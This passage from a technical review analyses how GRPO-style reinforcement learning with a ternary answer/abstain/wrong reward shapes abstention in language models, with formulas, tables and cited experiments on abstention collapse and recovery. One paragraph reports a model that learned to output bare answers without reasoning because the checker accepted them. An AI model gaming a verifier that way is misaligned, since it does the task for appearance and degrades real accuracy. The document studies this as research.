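| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 43% | 78% |
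| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 92% | 92% | 98% |

When the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains, the ternary reward produces far fewer zero-variance groups than the binary one. On a hard question with an answer rate of 0.9, the share of such groups drops from 69 to 29 percent, because a single abstention alongside seven wrong answers makes the rewards differ. The advantage disappears when the model always answers and mostly disappears when it nearly always abstains.

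Aphale and Liu also calculate how rare correct responses must be for more than half of all groups to have equal binary rewards. The threshold is 15.9 percent for groups of four, 8.3 percent for groups of eight, 4.2 percent for sixteen and 2.1 percent for thirty-two. It is roughly 0.69/G, where G is the group size, so doubling the group size only halves it. The same thresholds apply to the answer rate under the ternary reward. With groups of eight, more than half consist entirely of abstentions once the model answers less than 8.3 percent of the time.

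Aphale and Liu use the formula to explain a failed training run. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then applied GRPO with a binary reward. The version fine-tuned longest started with the highest success rate, 18.7 percent, but in one run that rate had fallen to 2.0 percent by step 200. If every problem had that rate, 85 percent of groups of eight would have equal rewards. This estimate uses the average over 40 test problems rather than a count of training groups, and the share would be higher if success rates varied between problems. For example, if the model had a 20 percent success rate on a tenth of the problems and never solved the rest, the average would still be 2 percent, but 92 percent of groups would have equal rewards.

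### What is left of the update

When all rewards in a group are equal, the GRPO formula divides zero by zero, because each reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. A small constant added to the denominator, as in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes the advantage zero instead of undefined. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero by convention when the standard deviation is zero.

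A group of eight wrong answers therefore has the same effect as a group of eight correct ones. Each wrong answer loses λ points, but raising λ changes nothing because it lowers each reward and the group's mean by the same amount. If the model always answers a question, any method that learns only from sampled responses, including GRPO, gets no information about what abstaining would have earned.

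Only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the model toward its starting point. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* uses, it lowers the probability of each sampled token that has become more likely than it was in the reference model, with a weight of at most β. In a group of eight abstentions, it can make abstaining slightly less likely if the model originally abstained less. But Gao and colleagues set β to 0.001, while a single answer among seven abstentions has a standardized advantage of +2.65 or −2.65, depending on whether its reward is higher or lower than theirs. The penalty is therefore very weak compared with the reward signal, as long as other questions in the batch still supply one.

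Many runs omit even the KL penalty. Aphale and Liu set its weight, β, to zero in their main experiments, so an equal-reward group adds nothing to the update. Hu and colleagues also set β to zero, but their method adds a bonus for correct answers that differ from earlier ones, so all-correct groups can still produce an update, while all-wrong groups produce none. When Aphale and Liu tried a β of 0.01 on two versions of their model, the best share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 82 to 68 percent for one and from 53 to 46 percent for the other. They used one random seed and one nonzero value of β, so a different strength might have done better. Still, the penalty contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't replace the missing signal.

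*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on these questions alone. The researchers sampled 512 responses per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model for mathematics, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They kept 190 questions on which all 512 attempts had the same outcome and trained the model on those with GRPO. The average advantage vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model near its starting point. It didn't improve the model's mathematics.

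That agrees with the formula, but the set mixes questions the model solved 512 times with questions it failed 512 times, so it doesn't test failure alone. The reward was also binary. A model that could abstain, and earned more for abstaining than for a wrong answer, would get a signal from some of the failed questions.

### A question with no chance of success

Suppose a question asks for a fact the model has never encountered, so q is 0. Under the binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so every group has equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question. It can therefore keep inventing answers to that question throughout training.

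Under the ternary reward, one abstention among wrong answers is enough to produce an update. The group then contains only two different rewards, so the penalty λ cancels when the advantages are standardized. With one abstention and seven wrong answers, the advantages are +2.65 for the abstention and −0.38 for each wrong answer, for any λ. Without division by the standard deviation, the update points the same way but its size is proportional to λ. Gao and colleagues note that such groups favour abstaining whenever it is rewarded more than an error. In the models they sampled, these were the most common of the groups that affected abstention.

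No group contains a correct answer, so no group can push the model toward answering this question. The abstention rate can therefore only rise, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and of training on other questions. How fast it rises depends on how often the model already abstains. The table gives the share of groups of eight that contain both abstentions and wrong answers. It also gives the average push toward abstaining, which is the sum of the abstentions' advantages in each group, averaged over all groups.

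| Abstention rate | Groups with both outcomes | Standardized push | Mean-centred push, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 83% | 2.70 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 99% | 3.71 | 1.75 |

When the model abstains 1 percent of the time, it learns from only about one group in 13. At 5 percent, it learns from one in three, and the push toward abstaining is more than four times as strong. The first few abstentions therefore make later ones more frequent, and the increase accelerates.

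Models differ a lot in how often they abstain before training. Gao and colleagues told two open models to answer or, if unsure, to abstain. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained 6.0 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 32.5 percent. If each model abstained at the same rate on every question, 39 percent of Llama's groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, and 96 percent of Qwen's. On biomedical questions, Llama abstained only 0.3 percent of the time, so under the same assumption 2.4 percent of its groups would contain an abstention. The actual shares are lower because models abstain more on some questions than on others.

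A model can't learn to abstain in this way if it abstains so rarely that training never samples an abstention, even though it gives every response some probability. Gao and colleagues trained for one pass over 19,200 questions with a group of eight responses for each, or 153,600 responses in total. If a model abstained once in a million responses, a run of that size would have an 86 percent chance of containing no abstentions.

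In one experiment, they trained Llama in two stages, first with a binary reward and then with a reward that gives credit for abstaining when the group contains no correct answer. The first stage removed abstention entirely, and the second couldn't restore it because the model no longer sampled any abstentions to reward. The final model answered 55.5 percent of NaturalQuestions correctly and 44.5 percent incorrectly, with no abstentions. When the first stage instead used the binary reward for half of the questions and the second-stage reward for the other half, the final model abstained 40.6 percent of the time.

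Training only on easy questions can cause a similar problem. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model answered correctly about 90 percent of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5 percent of the test questions and got 51.0 percent wrong. Their reward gives credit for abstaining only in groups without a correct answer, which easy questions rarely produce. A model needs to fail some questions in training to learn when to abstain.

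The model could still learn to abstain on a question it always fails if it abstains on others in the training set, because updates on some problems carried over strongly to others in the models that Bottman and Oblomkov examined. If the model never abstains on any question, it can't learn to abstain this way either.

### Rare success looks like no success

The training program has access to only eight responses, not to q, so a group with no correct answer may come from an impossible question or from one the model solves occasionally. The table shows how often a group contains no correct answer.

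| Success rate q | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | 0% |

If the model's success rate on a question is 5 percent, two thirds of groups of eight contain no successes and look the same as groups from an impossible question. The model would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Even 512 failures don't establish that a question is impossible, because a model with a success rate of 0.1 percent still fails 512 times in a row 60 percent of the time.

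In practice, models solve many problems only occasionally. Before reinforcement learning, the models that Aphale and Liu fine-tuned from Qwen succeeded in 15 to 19 percent of programming attempts on average, depending on how long they were fine-tuned. Given 64 attempts per problem, they solved 90 to 93 percent of the problems at least once. So such a model can probably solve most of the problems that it fails eight times in a row. For this reason, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes its "hard" questions, unsolved in eight attempts, as having a low probability of success rather than as unsolvable.

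Gao and colleagues make the judgement explicit. Their reward treats a question as unsolvable, for that update, whenever the group contains no correct answer. They compared group sizes on NaturalQuestions:

| Group size | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 42.2% |

They attribute the poor result with groups of four to solvable questions being labelled unsolvable because the sample was so small. The drop fits that explanation, but the lack of any gain from groups of 8 to groups of 16 doesn't fit as well. Among questions the model solves 10 percent of the time, that increase cuts the share falsely labelled unsolvable from 43 to 19 percent, which should have helped if false labels were the main limit. This was also a single comparison on one model.

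The ternary reward attaches no such label, and groups that contain a success can partly offset the ones that don't. With mean-centred advantages, the average update still follows Chow's rule. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should abstain whether its success rate is 0.05 or 0. Confusing the two questions therefore causes no error in the current decision, but further training could raise the success rate on the question it sometimes gets right.

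### How abstaining slows learning

The ternary reward trains two things at once: whether to answer, and which answer to give. If one treats these as separate choices on a single question, the expected mean-centred push toward correct answers and away from wrong ones is

(G − 1) × h × (1 + λ) × q(1 − q).

This is never negative, so training on a question tends to raise its success rate. But it is proportional to the answer rate h, so a model that abstains 99 percent of the time improves its answers at a hundredth of the speed of one that always answers. The factor q(1 − q) also makes improvement slow when success is rare, and stops it when q is 0.

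The same shortage of answers makes a mistaken abstention hard to correct. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold for answering is a success rate of 0.2, so the model should answer a question with a success rate of 0.3. But if it has come to abstain on that question 99 percent of the time, perhaps because its success rate used to be lower, 92.3 percent of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions. Only 2.4 percent, or about one group in 42, contain a correct answer. In a run like that of Gao and colleagues, which uses each question once, the model would never produce a correct answer to most such questions.

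A higher success rate when the model does answer helps little, because it so rarely answers. Even if it were right 90 percent of the time, only 7 percent of groups would contain a correct answer. The model can therefore learn the fact elsewhere, for instance from a related question, and still abstain on this one.

With mean-centred advantages, the rare answers still push the model in the right direction on average. The expected push toward answering in this example is 0.009, compared with 0.22 if the model answered half the time, so the correction is about 25 times slower. With standardized advantages, the effective penalty is 1 when answers are rare, which puts a success rate of 0.3 below the threshold for answering, so the update makes the mistaken abstention more likely.

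### How much credit a rare correct answer gets

Yang and colleagues found that, in groups with mixed results, the group-relative advantage of a rare correct answer to a very hard question is too small in one sense. The size of this bias matters because a low success rate can rise only through such answers.

When the reward is binary and each of a group's eight responses has a 5 percent chance of being correct, the true average reward is 0.05. Using that average as the baseline would give a correct answer an advantage of +0.95 and a wrong one −0.05. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which is at least 0.125 in a group with mixed results because at least one of the eight responses is correct. Whenever the true success rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, the mean of a mixed group is always too high, so every advantage in it is too low. In this example, the formulas of Yang and colleagues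 give average advantages in mixed groups of +0.83 for correct answers and −0.145 for wrong ones.

The shortfall for correct answers is less serious than it sounds. If p is the chance that a response is correct, the average advantage of a correct answer in a mixed group is

(G − 1)(1 − p) / (G(1 − pᴳ⁻¹)).

For small p, this is almost exactly (G − 1)/G times the intended value of 1 − p. A group of eight therefore reduces it by one eighth, whether the success rate is 5 percent or 0.1 percent. The same constant factor separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO, so a slightly higher learning rate would offset it. Wrong answers in mixed groups get nearly three times their intended deduction, while those in all-wrong groups get none, and overall these differences nearly balance.

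Dividing by the standard deviation leaves a larger gap. At a 5 percent success rate, a correct answer would get an advantage of 4.36 if it were calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, but it gets 2.35 on average in mixed groups of eight. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or 2.65, while the advantage based on the true values grows as success becomes rarer and reaches 9.95 at 1 percent. It is debatable whether a single success deserves that much weight, since the true-value advantage is large only because the division magnifies differences on questions where the rewards barely vary.

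Yang and colleagues propose a correction that increases the weight of correct answers on questions that look hard compared with the model's recent results, and decreases it on easy ones. Applied to GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the correction raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 percent, and accuracy on the hardest levels of one benchmark by 3.4 points. The models had no option to abstain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction would keep a model answering hard questions under a ternary reward. It also can't help when a group contains no correct answer, because it multiplies advantages that are already zero.

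### Is abstaining on a hard question a mistake?

If q really is 0 and will stay there, the developer wants the model to abstain, because every answer is wrong and loses λ points. With the binary reward, the model would keep guessing indefinitely. The ternary reward gradually trains it to stop, provided it sometimes abstains at the start.

Abstaining can also make sense when the model succeeds only rarely, because its occasional correct answers may be flukes. In an extreme example from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning, and the checker accepted it because the number was right. After 58 training steps on that question alone, the model had learned to skip the reasoning. Its average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test had fallen from 65.0 to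 48.4 percent.

The problem was milder with larger training sets. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on questions it had initially failed in all eight attempts, its average score on five benchmarks fell slightly, from 36.1 to 35.5 percent. Training on questions it had solved at least once in eight attempts raised the score to 47.6 percent. A model like this might lose little by abstaining on the hardest questions, and abstaining might prevent some harmful updates, but the researchers did not give it that option.

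On factual questions, however, a model does seem to learn from questions that it first answers wrongly. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, training with a binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on NaturalQuestions from 38.7 to 56.3 percent. The original model had abstained on only 6.0 percent of the questions, so at least 11.6 points of the gain must have come from questions that it had answered wrongly. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers reached only 40.0 percent, so learning the expected answer format probably doesn't explain the rise. If the model had stopped answering those questions early in training, it would have had much less chance to improve on them.

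Hard questions were useful in the abstention experiments too. Gao and colleagues used their two-stage method to train Llama on questions that it initially answered correctly about 10 percent of the time. It then answered 43.0 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 42.7 percent after training on questions with an initial success rate of about 40 percent. The first stage of that method encourages answering, so the same questions might be less useful under a plain ternary reward.

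Whether abstention is a mistake thus depends partly on when it happens. Abstaining below the threshold loses nothing late in training, when the success rate on a question has stopped rising, but early on it can prevent the model from learning an answer within its reach. The ternary reward scores an abstention 0 in both cases.

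## When does abstention become the default answer?

Some training runs have ended in abstention collapse, where the model abstains on nearly every question, including ones it can solve. This is much worse than wrongly learning to abstain on one question, which loses only the points for that question.

### A collapse with a penalty of 1

Gao and colleagues saw this in a pilot study that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with two different rewards. Under the binary reward, abstention fell to zero early in training and accuracy then rose steadily. Under the ternary reward with a penalty of 1, abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, often until the model abstained on every question. Accuracy under the ternary reward dropped early at all three batch sizes they compared (64, 128 and 256), and with a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question. All answers in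 a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. That run may have done worst because smaller batches give noisier updates, but the experiment didn't test this.

These runs used GRPO's standardized advantages. With a penalty of 1, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the threshold at 0.5, so a shifted threshold can't explain the collapse. The division can still speed up the collapse. A single wrong answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.88 without it, so the last answers disappear about three times as fast at the same learning rate.

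Gao and colleagues argue that abstention becomes the default because most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups always make abstaining more likely. This explains why abstention rises on hard questions, where it should, but not why the model also stops answering questions it used to get right. Groups for those questions contain correct answers and mostly make abstaining less likely.

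Abstention must therefore spread from some questions to others, and results on other benchmarks support this. The ternary run that Gao and colleagues used as their main comparison did not collapse completely, ending with 53.6 percent abstentions on NaturalQuestions, its only training dataset. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, abstention rose from 0.3 to 18.1 percent, while correct answers fell by 9.8 points and wrong ones by 8.0. The answers lost to abstention were thus right slightly more often than wrong, so the model would have scored better by keeping them under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

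### Separate decisions and shared parameters

Che and colleagues start from an idealized model with one parameter per question, its log-odds of answering, v. Let v₀ be the log-odds before training. As before, m is the expected reward for answering and β the strength of the KL penalty. On average, training without division by the standard deviation changes v at a rate proportional to

h(1 − h) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

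v stops changing when the bracket is zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. Since β is small, m/β usually determines the sign of v. Suppose the penalty is 4, β is 0.001 and the model starts out answering 88 percent of the time, so that v₀ is 2. With a success rate of 0.7, m is −0.5 and v moves toward −498, so the model learns to always abstain, while with a success rate of 0.85, m is +0.25 and v moves toward +252, so it learns to always answer. Only success rates between 0.7996 and 0.8 lead to the wrong decision. In Che and colleagues' simulation of such a model, it answered 25.9 percent of questions, the same share as the best possible policy.

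Real language models use the same parameters for all questions. To model this simply, suppose the log-odds for each question are the sum of a question-specific term and a term shared by all questions. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its success rate is above 0.82. If its success rate is 0.25 on eight questions and 0.95 on two, it should answer only the two easy ones.

Answering an easy question earns +0.73 on average, and answering a hard one earns −3.13. If the answer rate is the same on all ten, the push on the shared part is proportional to the sum over the questions, which is −23.55. With equal learning rates for both parts, the log-odds of answering change by

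- +0.73 − 23.55 = −22.8 on an easy question
- −3.13 − 23.55 = −26.7 on a hard question

each multiplied by h(1 − h). The easy questions lose answers almost as fast as the hard ones, even though their own groups favor answering. This arithmetic is only an illustration, but updates carried over about this strongly in the models that Bottman and Oblomkov measured.

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, collapse occurs only when all three of these conditions hold. The average success rate must be below the threshold t*, so that answering every question loses points on average. The questions must share a bounded signal of how likely the model is to be right. Abstention must also be an action the model takes during training, rather than a rule developers apply afterwards to confidence reports.

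The condition on average rewards is easy to meet on hard factual questions. Before training, Llama was right on about 41 percent of the NaturalQuestions items it answered, so with a penalty of 1, answering everything would have lost points on average. Larger models can be in the same position. When AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark that scores answers +1, 0 or −1, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer from this that training the other models with a penalty of 1 on such questions would at first increase abstention, assuming that each model already abstains below a sharp confidence threshold.

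By the same condition, each model has a break-even penalty of q/(1 − q), where q is its average success rate. Above that penalty, answering every question loses points. Che and colleagues calculated the ratio of correct to wrong answers for four models on public leaderboards as 0.73, 0.79, 1.00 and 1.17, so a penalty below one model's break-even point may be above another's.

### Why the KL penalty fades too

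The KL penalty may fail to stop a collapse. In the formula for the change in v, the factor h(1 − h) multiplies both the KL term and the reward term, so both become tiny when the model almost always abstains.

Suppose the answer rate has fallen from 88 to 0.1 percent. The log-odds have moved by 8.9, so with β at 0.001 the restoring term in the bracket is 0.0089. In the ten-question example, the average reward for answering is −2.36, about 265 times as large in magnitude. The factor h(1 − h) then reduces both terms to a thousandth. In the simplified model of Che and colleagues, with β at 0.01, the two terms would balance only at an answer rate of about 10⁻¹³.

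The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's own responses, so answers it no longer gives add nothing to the penalty. For a model that always abstains, the penalty is β × log(1/(1 − h₀)) per question, where h₀ is its answer rate before training. With an initial answer rate of 88 percent and a β of 0.001, that is 0.002 points. Using a model fitted to leaderboard data, Che and colleagues calculated that β would have to exceed 0.116 before total abstention scored worse than the starting model. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. For a model that initially answers 99.9 percent of the time, the required value drops to 0.041, which is inside that range. Even then, the penalty's effect on training weakens as answers become rarer.

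The effect of an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its responses, fades in the same way. The effect of a KL penalty that averages over the starting model's responses doesn't, because it still penalizes the model for giving low probability to answers that the starting model would have given. Its pull on the log-odds is β(h₀ − h), which approaches βh₀ as answers disappear. This prevents the answer rate from reaching zero but doesn't keep it high. In the ten-question example with β at 0.001, the pull would balance the reward's push at an answer rate of about 0.04 percent.

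The argument about fading doesn't carry over exactly to standard GRPO. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* uses, the program estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens and differentiates that estimate directly. When the samples come from the current model, the average gradient matches that of the version of the KL penalty that doesn't fade, but nearly all of the pull comes from rare answers. If the answer rate has fallen from 88 to 0.1 percent and β is 0.001, a sampled answer gets an upward push of 0.88, while a sampled abstention gets almost none. Only 0.8 percent of groups of eight would contain an answer. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run. A run that samples no answers gets essentially no help from the KL penalty in either form.

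### The plateau after the collapse

A collapse into abstention can look like progress in the training logs. Suppose all questions share the same log-odds of being answered, the answer rate h is already small, and each answer loses D points on average. Under mean-centred updates, the log-odds fall at a rate proportional to Dh, so the answer rate falls at a rate proportional to Dh². After training time t, h is approximately 1/(Dt), in suitable units. The average number of points lost per question is Dh, or about 1/t, which does not depend on D. The average reward therefore rises from a negative value toward zero, quickly at first and then slowly, while the model answers less often.

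Che and colleagues simulated this with two equally common kinds of question, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Instead of a language model, they used a small decision rule that received a noisy signal of each question's kind. With the clearest signal and a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the best policy would have answered 46.9 percent of the questions. After 10,000 units of training time, the trained rule answered none under greedy decoding, whether the signal was weak, medium or strong. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earned a positive reward on average, and the rule learned the best policy.

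The plateau isn't necessarily permanent. The rule still samples an occasional answer, and training slowly makes it more sensitive to the signal, so a growing share of those answers goes to easy questions. Eventually these answers earn points on average, and the answer rate starts to rise. With the medium signal, the rise began after about 11,500 time units, but greedy decoding produced no answers until somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000. With the weak and the strong signal, greedy decoding produced no answers even after 10 million time units.

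The bound on the signal is what makes the escape so slow. In the simulated rule, the log-odds of answering are

v = c₀ + c × φ,

where c₀ is a shared bias, φ is the signal squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the sensitivity to it. However clear the signal is, it can't change the log-odds by more than the size of c. That size grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the time needed to offset a very negative bias grows exponentially. When Che and colleagues removed the bound, the rule recovered by about 10,000 time units and reached the best possible score.

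### What the proofs cover

The result for separate parameters is proved for idealized training that follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. The shared factor h(1 − h) follows algebraically for any decision between two options, as long as the KL penalty averages over the trained model's responses.

Che and colleagues prove the law that the loss falls like 1/t in a narrower setting, a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen model, again with exact average gradients. The upper limit on the loss requires only that the KL penalty oppose at most half of the reward's effect, which one can check from logged gradients. The full law also needs several conditions to hold during the run, including some on the sign and size of the sensitivity c. The law is therefore easier to use for certifying a run from its logs than for predicting one in advance.

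The proof extends to models that generate whole responses, but only if separate parameters produce the answers and the refusals. In this extension, the KL penalty can also add slightly to the pressure to abstain. As training changes the wording and content of a model's answers, they drift away from the starting model and incur a larger penalty, while unchanged refusals incur no extra penalty.

None of these theorems cover an ordinary language model, because it uses the same parameters to produce answers and refusals. Finding out whether it collapses requires experiments.

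### Easy questions that went silent in ten steps

Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, using the RLOO advantage. The model's estimated success rate was between 0.15 and 0.35 on 80 percent of the questions and at least 0.90 on the other 20 percent. They chose this mixture so that always answering would earn less reward on average than always abstaining. Answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the success rate was above the threshold of 0.818, so the model should have answered the easy questions and abstained on the hard ones.

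The model's first token had to be either a symbol for answering or one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples. They tracked that probability on 500 easy questions held out of training.

The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to between 0.004 and 0.008 within ten training steps in all three random seeds, and by step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. Yet the model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right between 94 and 97 percent of the time on average when the researchers forced it to answer. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at each of several checkpoints. For between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the seed, accuracy stayed above the threshold with 95 percent confidence at every checkpoint.

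A control run used the same questions and random numbers but set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero, while still applying the KL penalty to them. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. This is strong evidence that the rewards on the hard questions made the model abstain on the easy ones. The control doesn't separately test the role of the KL penalty, which was present in both runs.

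By the end of training, neither the reward nor the KL penalty could have got the collapsed models answering again at any useful speed. On a fixed set of test questions, the collapsed models' reward gradient was exactly zero because every sampled response was an abstention, whereas the control's had a size of 108. The gradient of their KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

An audit of 3,600 graded answers found that the automatic checker often rejected correct answers with unusual wording, especially on the hard questions. This could have exaggerated the case for abstaining. After correcting for it, Che and colleagues put the average success rate on the whole mixture at about 0.46, still far below the threshold. The more important limitation is that the runs don't test models that phrase refusals freely or reason before deciding.

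A single run with Qwen2.5-7B started from a more cautious model. When the model could abstain, it answered 51 percent of the questions it could solve, compared with 91 percent without that option. Its median probability of answering fell sharply by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control run, this probability rose to 0.93 by step 10 and then to 1.

Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the collapsed 7B model began to answer again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it probably still abstained on about a third of the easy questions. A late escape fits the theory. The 1.5B models showed none in 8,000 steps, but one run is not enough to tell how much of that difference is due to model size. In either case, the collapse would have looked permanent to a developer who stopped after a few hundred steps.

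### The race between accuracy and abstention

The theory above mostly treats success rates as fixed, but they can rise as the model trains on its answers. If the average success rate rises above the threshold while the model still answers often enough, answering becomes worthwhile and the collapse reverses, a dynamic that Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

The main experiments use a Datalog task in which making a claim with a guaranteed reward counts as abstaining. When that reward exceeds the average reward for an attempt, the model makes fewer attempts from the start of training. But the attempts it still makes also train it to make better ones.

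To isolate the effect of this improvement, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded each attempt at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery's did not rise as the model got better. In nine matched pairs of runs, attempting a problem initially had a lower expected reward than abstaining. Five of the nine checker runs ended with the model attempting at least 60 percent of the problems, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

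In four of those pairs, the model's initial success rate was 0.77 and the break-even rate was about 0.81. With the checker, the model's attempt rate fell to between 6 and 48 percent, depending on the seed, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent by step 160. By then its success rate had risen to 0.86 or 0.87. When the break-even rate was 0.83, one of two runs recovered, and when it was 0.97, none did.

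Abstention can also become the default before the model improves enough for attempts to be worthwhile. On harder Datalog problems, the model started with a success rate of 0.66 and needed 0.72 for attempting to earn more than abstaining on average. It passed that threshold between steps 20 and 40, but by step 40 it was attempting only 4 to 15 percent of the problems. After 160 steps, the attempt rate had risen to only 20 to 47 percent across the three seeds. This fits the factor h(1 − h), which makes recovery slow once attempts are rare, even when attempting has the higher expected reward.

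Bottman and Oblomkov also built a small mathematical model of the race. It assumes that the success rate rises in proportion to the share of attempts, up to a limit. Before the runs on the harder problems finished, they recorded the model's prediction that each seed had a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three did. Chance seems to matter a lot close to break-even, since two runs that looked alike for the first 30 steps ended differently.

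Che and colleagues simulated a much less favorable case. The average success rate had to rise by 0.27 before answering everything would yield a net gain in reward. It had risen by only 0.005 by the end of the plateau, where answering still yielded a net loss, because the model answered too rarely to learn much.

Bottman and Oblomkov then tested an ordinary ternary reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right on 70.1 percent of the problems it answered. Its break-even penalty is therefore 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. None of the runs with a lower penalty collapsed.

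In one run with a penalty 1.25 times the break-even value, the model was still answering most held-out problems after 100 steps. The threshold success rate at that penalty is 0.746, so a rise of 4.5 points would have been enough to give answering everything a higher expected reward than abstaining. At four times the break-even value, the threshold is 0.904, and the model would have needed a rise of 20 points. In both runs at that penalty, the model collapsed to answering at most 3 percent of held-out problems.

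The race is a plausible explanation for the run that survived, but the researchers didn't run the lottery on this task. The model may also have learned which problems to answer, since many problems could have success rates above a threshold of 0.746 even though the average was 0.70.

Break-even penalties also let us compare these experiments with the others. The last three success rates in the table come from figures reported by Che and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, and the break-even penalties follow from those rates.

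| Experiment | Initial success rate | Break-even penalty | Penalty used | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottman and Oblomkov, GSM8K | 0.70 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 1.25 | Still answers most problems |
| Bottman and Oblomkov, GSM8K | 0.70 | 2.34 | 9.38 | 4 | Collapse |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.4 | 54% abstentions |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.9 | 83% abstentions |
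| Che and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | about 0.46 | 0.85 | 4.5 | 5.3 | Collapse |

The runs with the highest ratios collapsed, while those closer to break-even kept answering at least some questions. The ratio can't fully explain this, because the same penalty of 1 led to total abstention in the run by Gao and colleagues with a batch size of 64. The experiments also differ in their tasks and advantages, and Chow's rule calls for more abstention as the ratio rises. Still, the ratio is easy to measure before training, and a high value signals a risk of collapse. A developer could start with a lower penalty and raise it once the model has improved.

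Bottman and Oblomkov describe an earlier paper, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which found both temporary and permanent over-abstention in models trained with Reinforced Hesitation. Under one penalty, the model abstained too much at first and then recovered. Under a harsher penalty, it collapsed permanently into abstaining on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary phase as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model may instead have recovered because its answers improved in time to earn more reward than abstaining. A lottery reward, under which better answers earn nothing extra, could help distinguish these explanations. If the model still recovered, improving accuracy couldn't be the reason.

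## Why have other runs reduced errors without abstaining on everything?

Some runs with the plain ternary reward have reduced errors without abstaining on everything. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty of 1, standardized advantages and a KL weight of 0.001. Gao and colleagues used the same model and those three settings in the runs that ended in abstention. Yet the TruthRL model made less than half as many errors after training as before. It still answered 76 percent of the questions in its main test when it could look things up, and 55 percent when it couldn't.

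### TruthRL's results

The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web search results attached. In one setting the model could read up to 50 web pages per question, and in the other it had to rely on memory. The prompt told it to reason step by step and to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Another language model judged whether an answer matched the reference.

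The table gives the results on CRAG in percent. The binary reward here was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, with web pages | untrained | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | binary | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | ternary | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, from memory | untrained | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
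| | binary | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| | ternary | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with web pages | untrained | 49.0 | 38.4 | 12.6 |
| | binary | 53.7 | 45.3 | 1.0 |
| | ternary | 50.4 | 17.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | untrained | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| | binary | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| | ternary | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

The ternary reward cut errors sharply in all four cases. The models also gave more correct answers than before training when they were given web pages, but fewer when they answered from memory.

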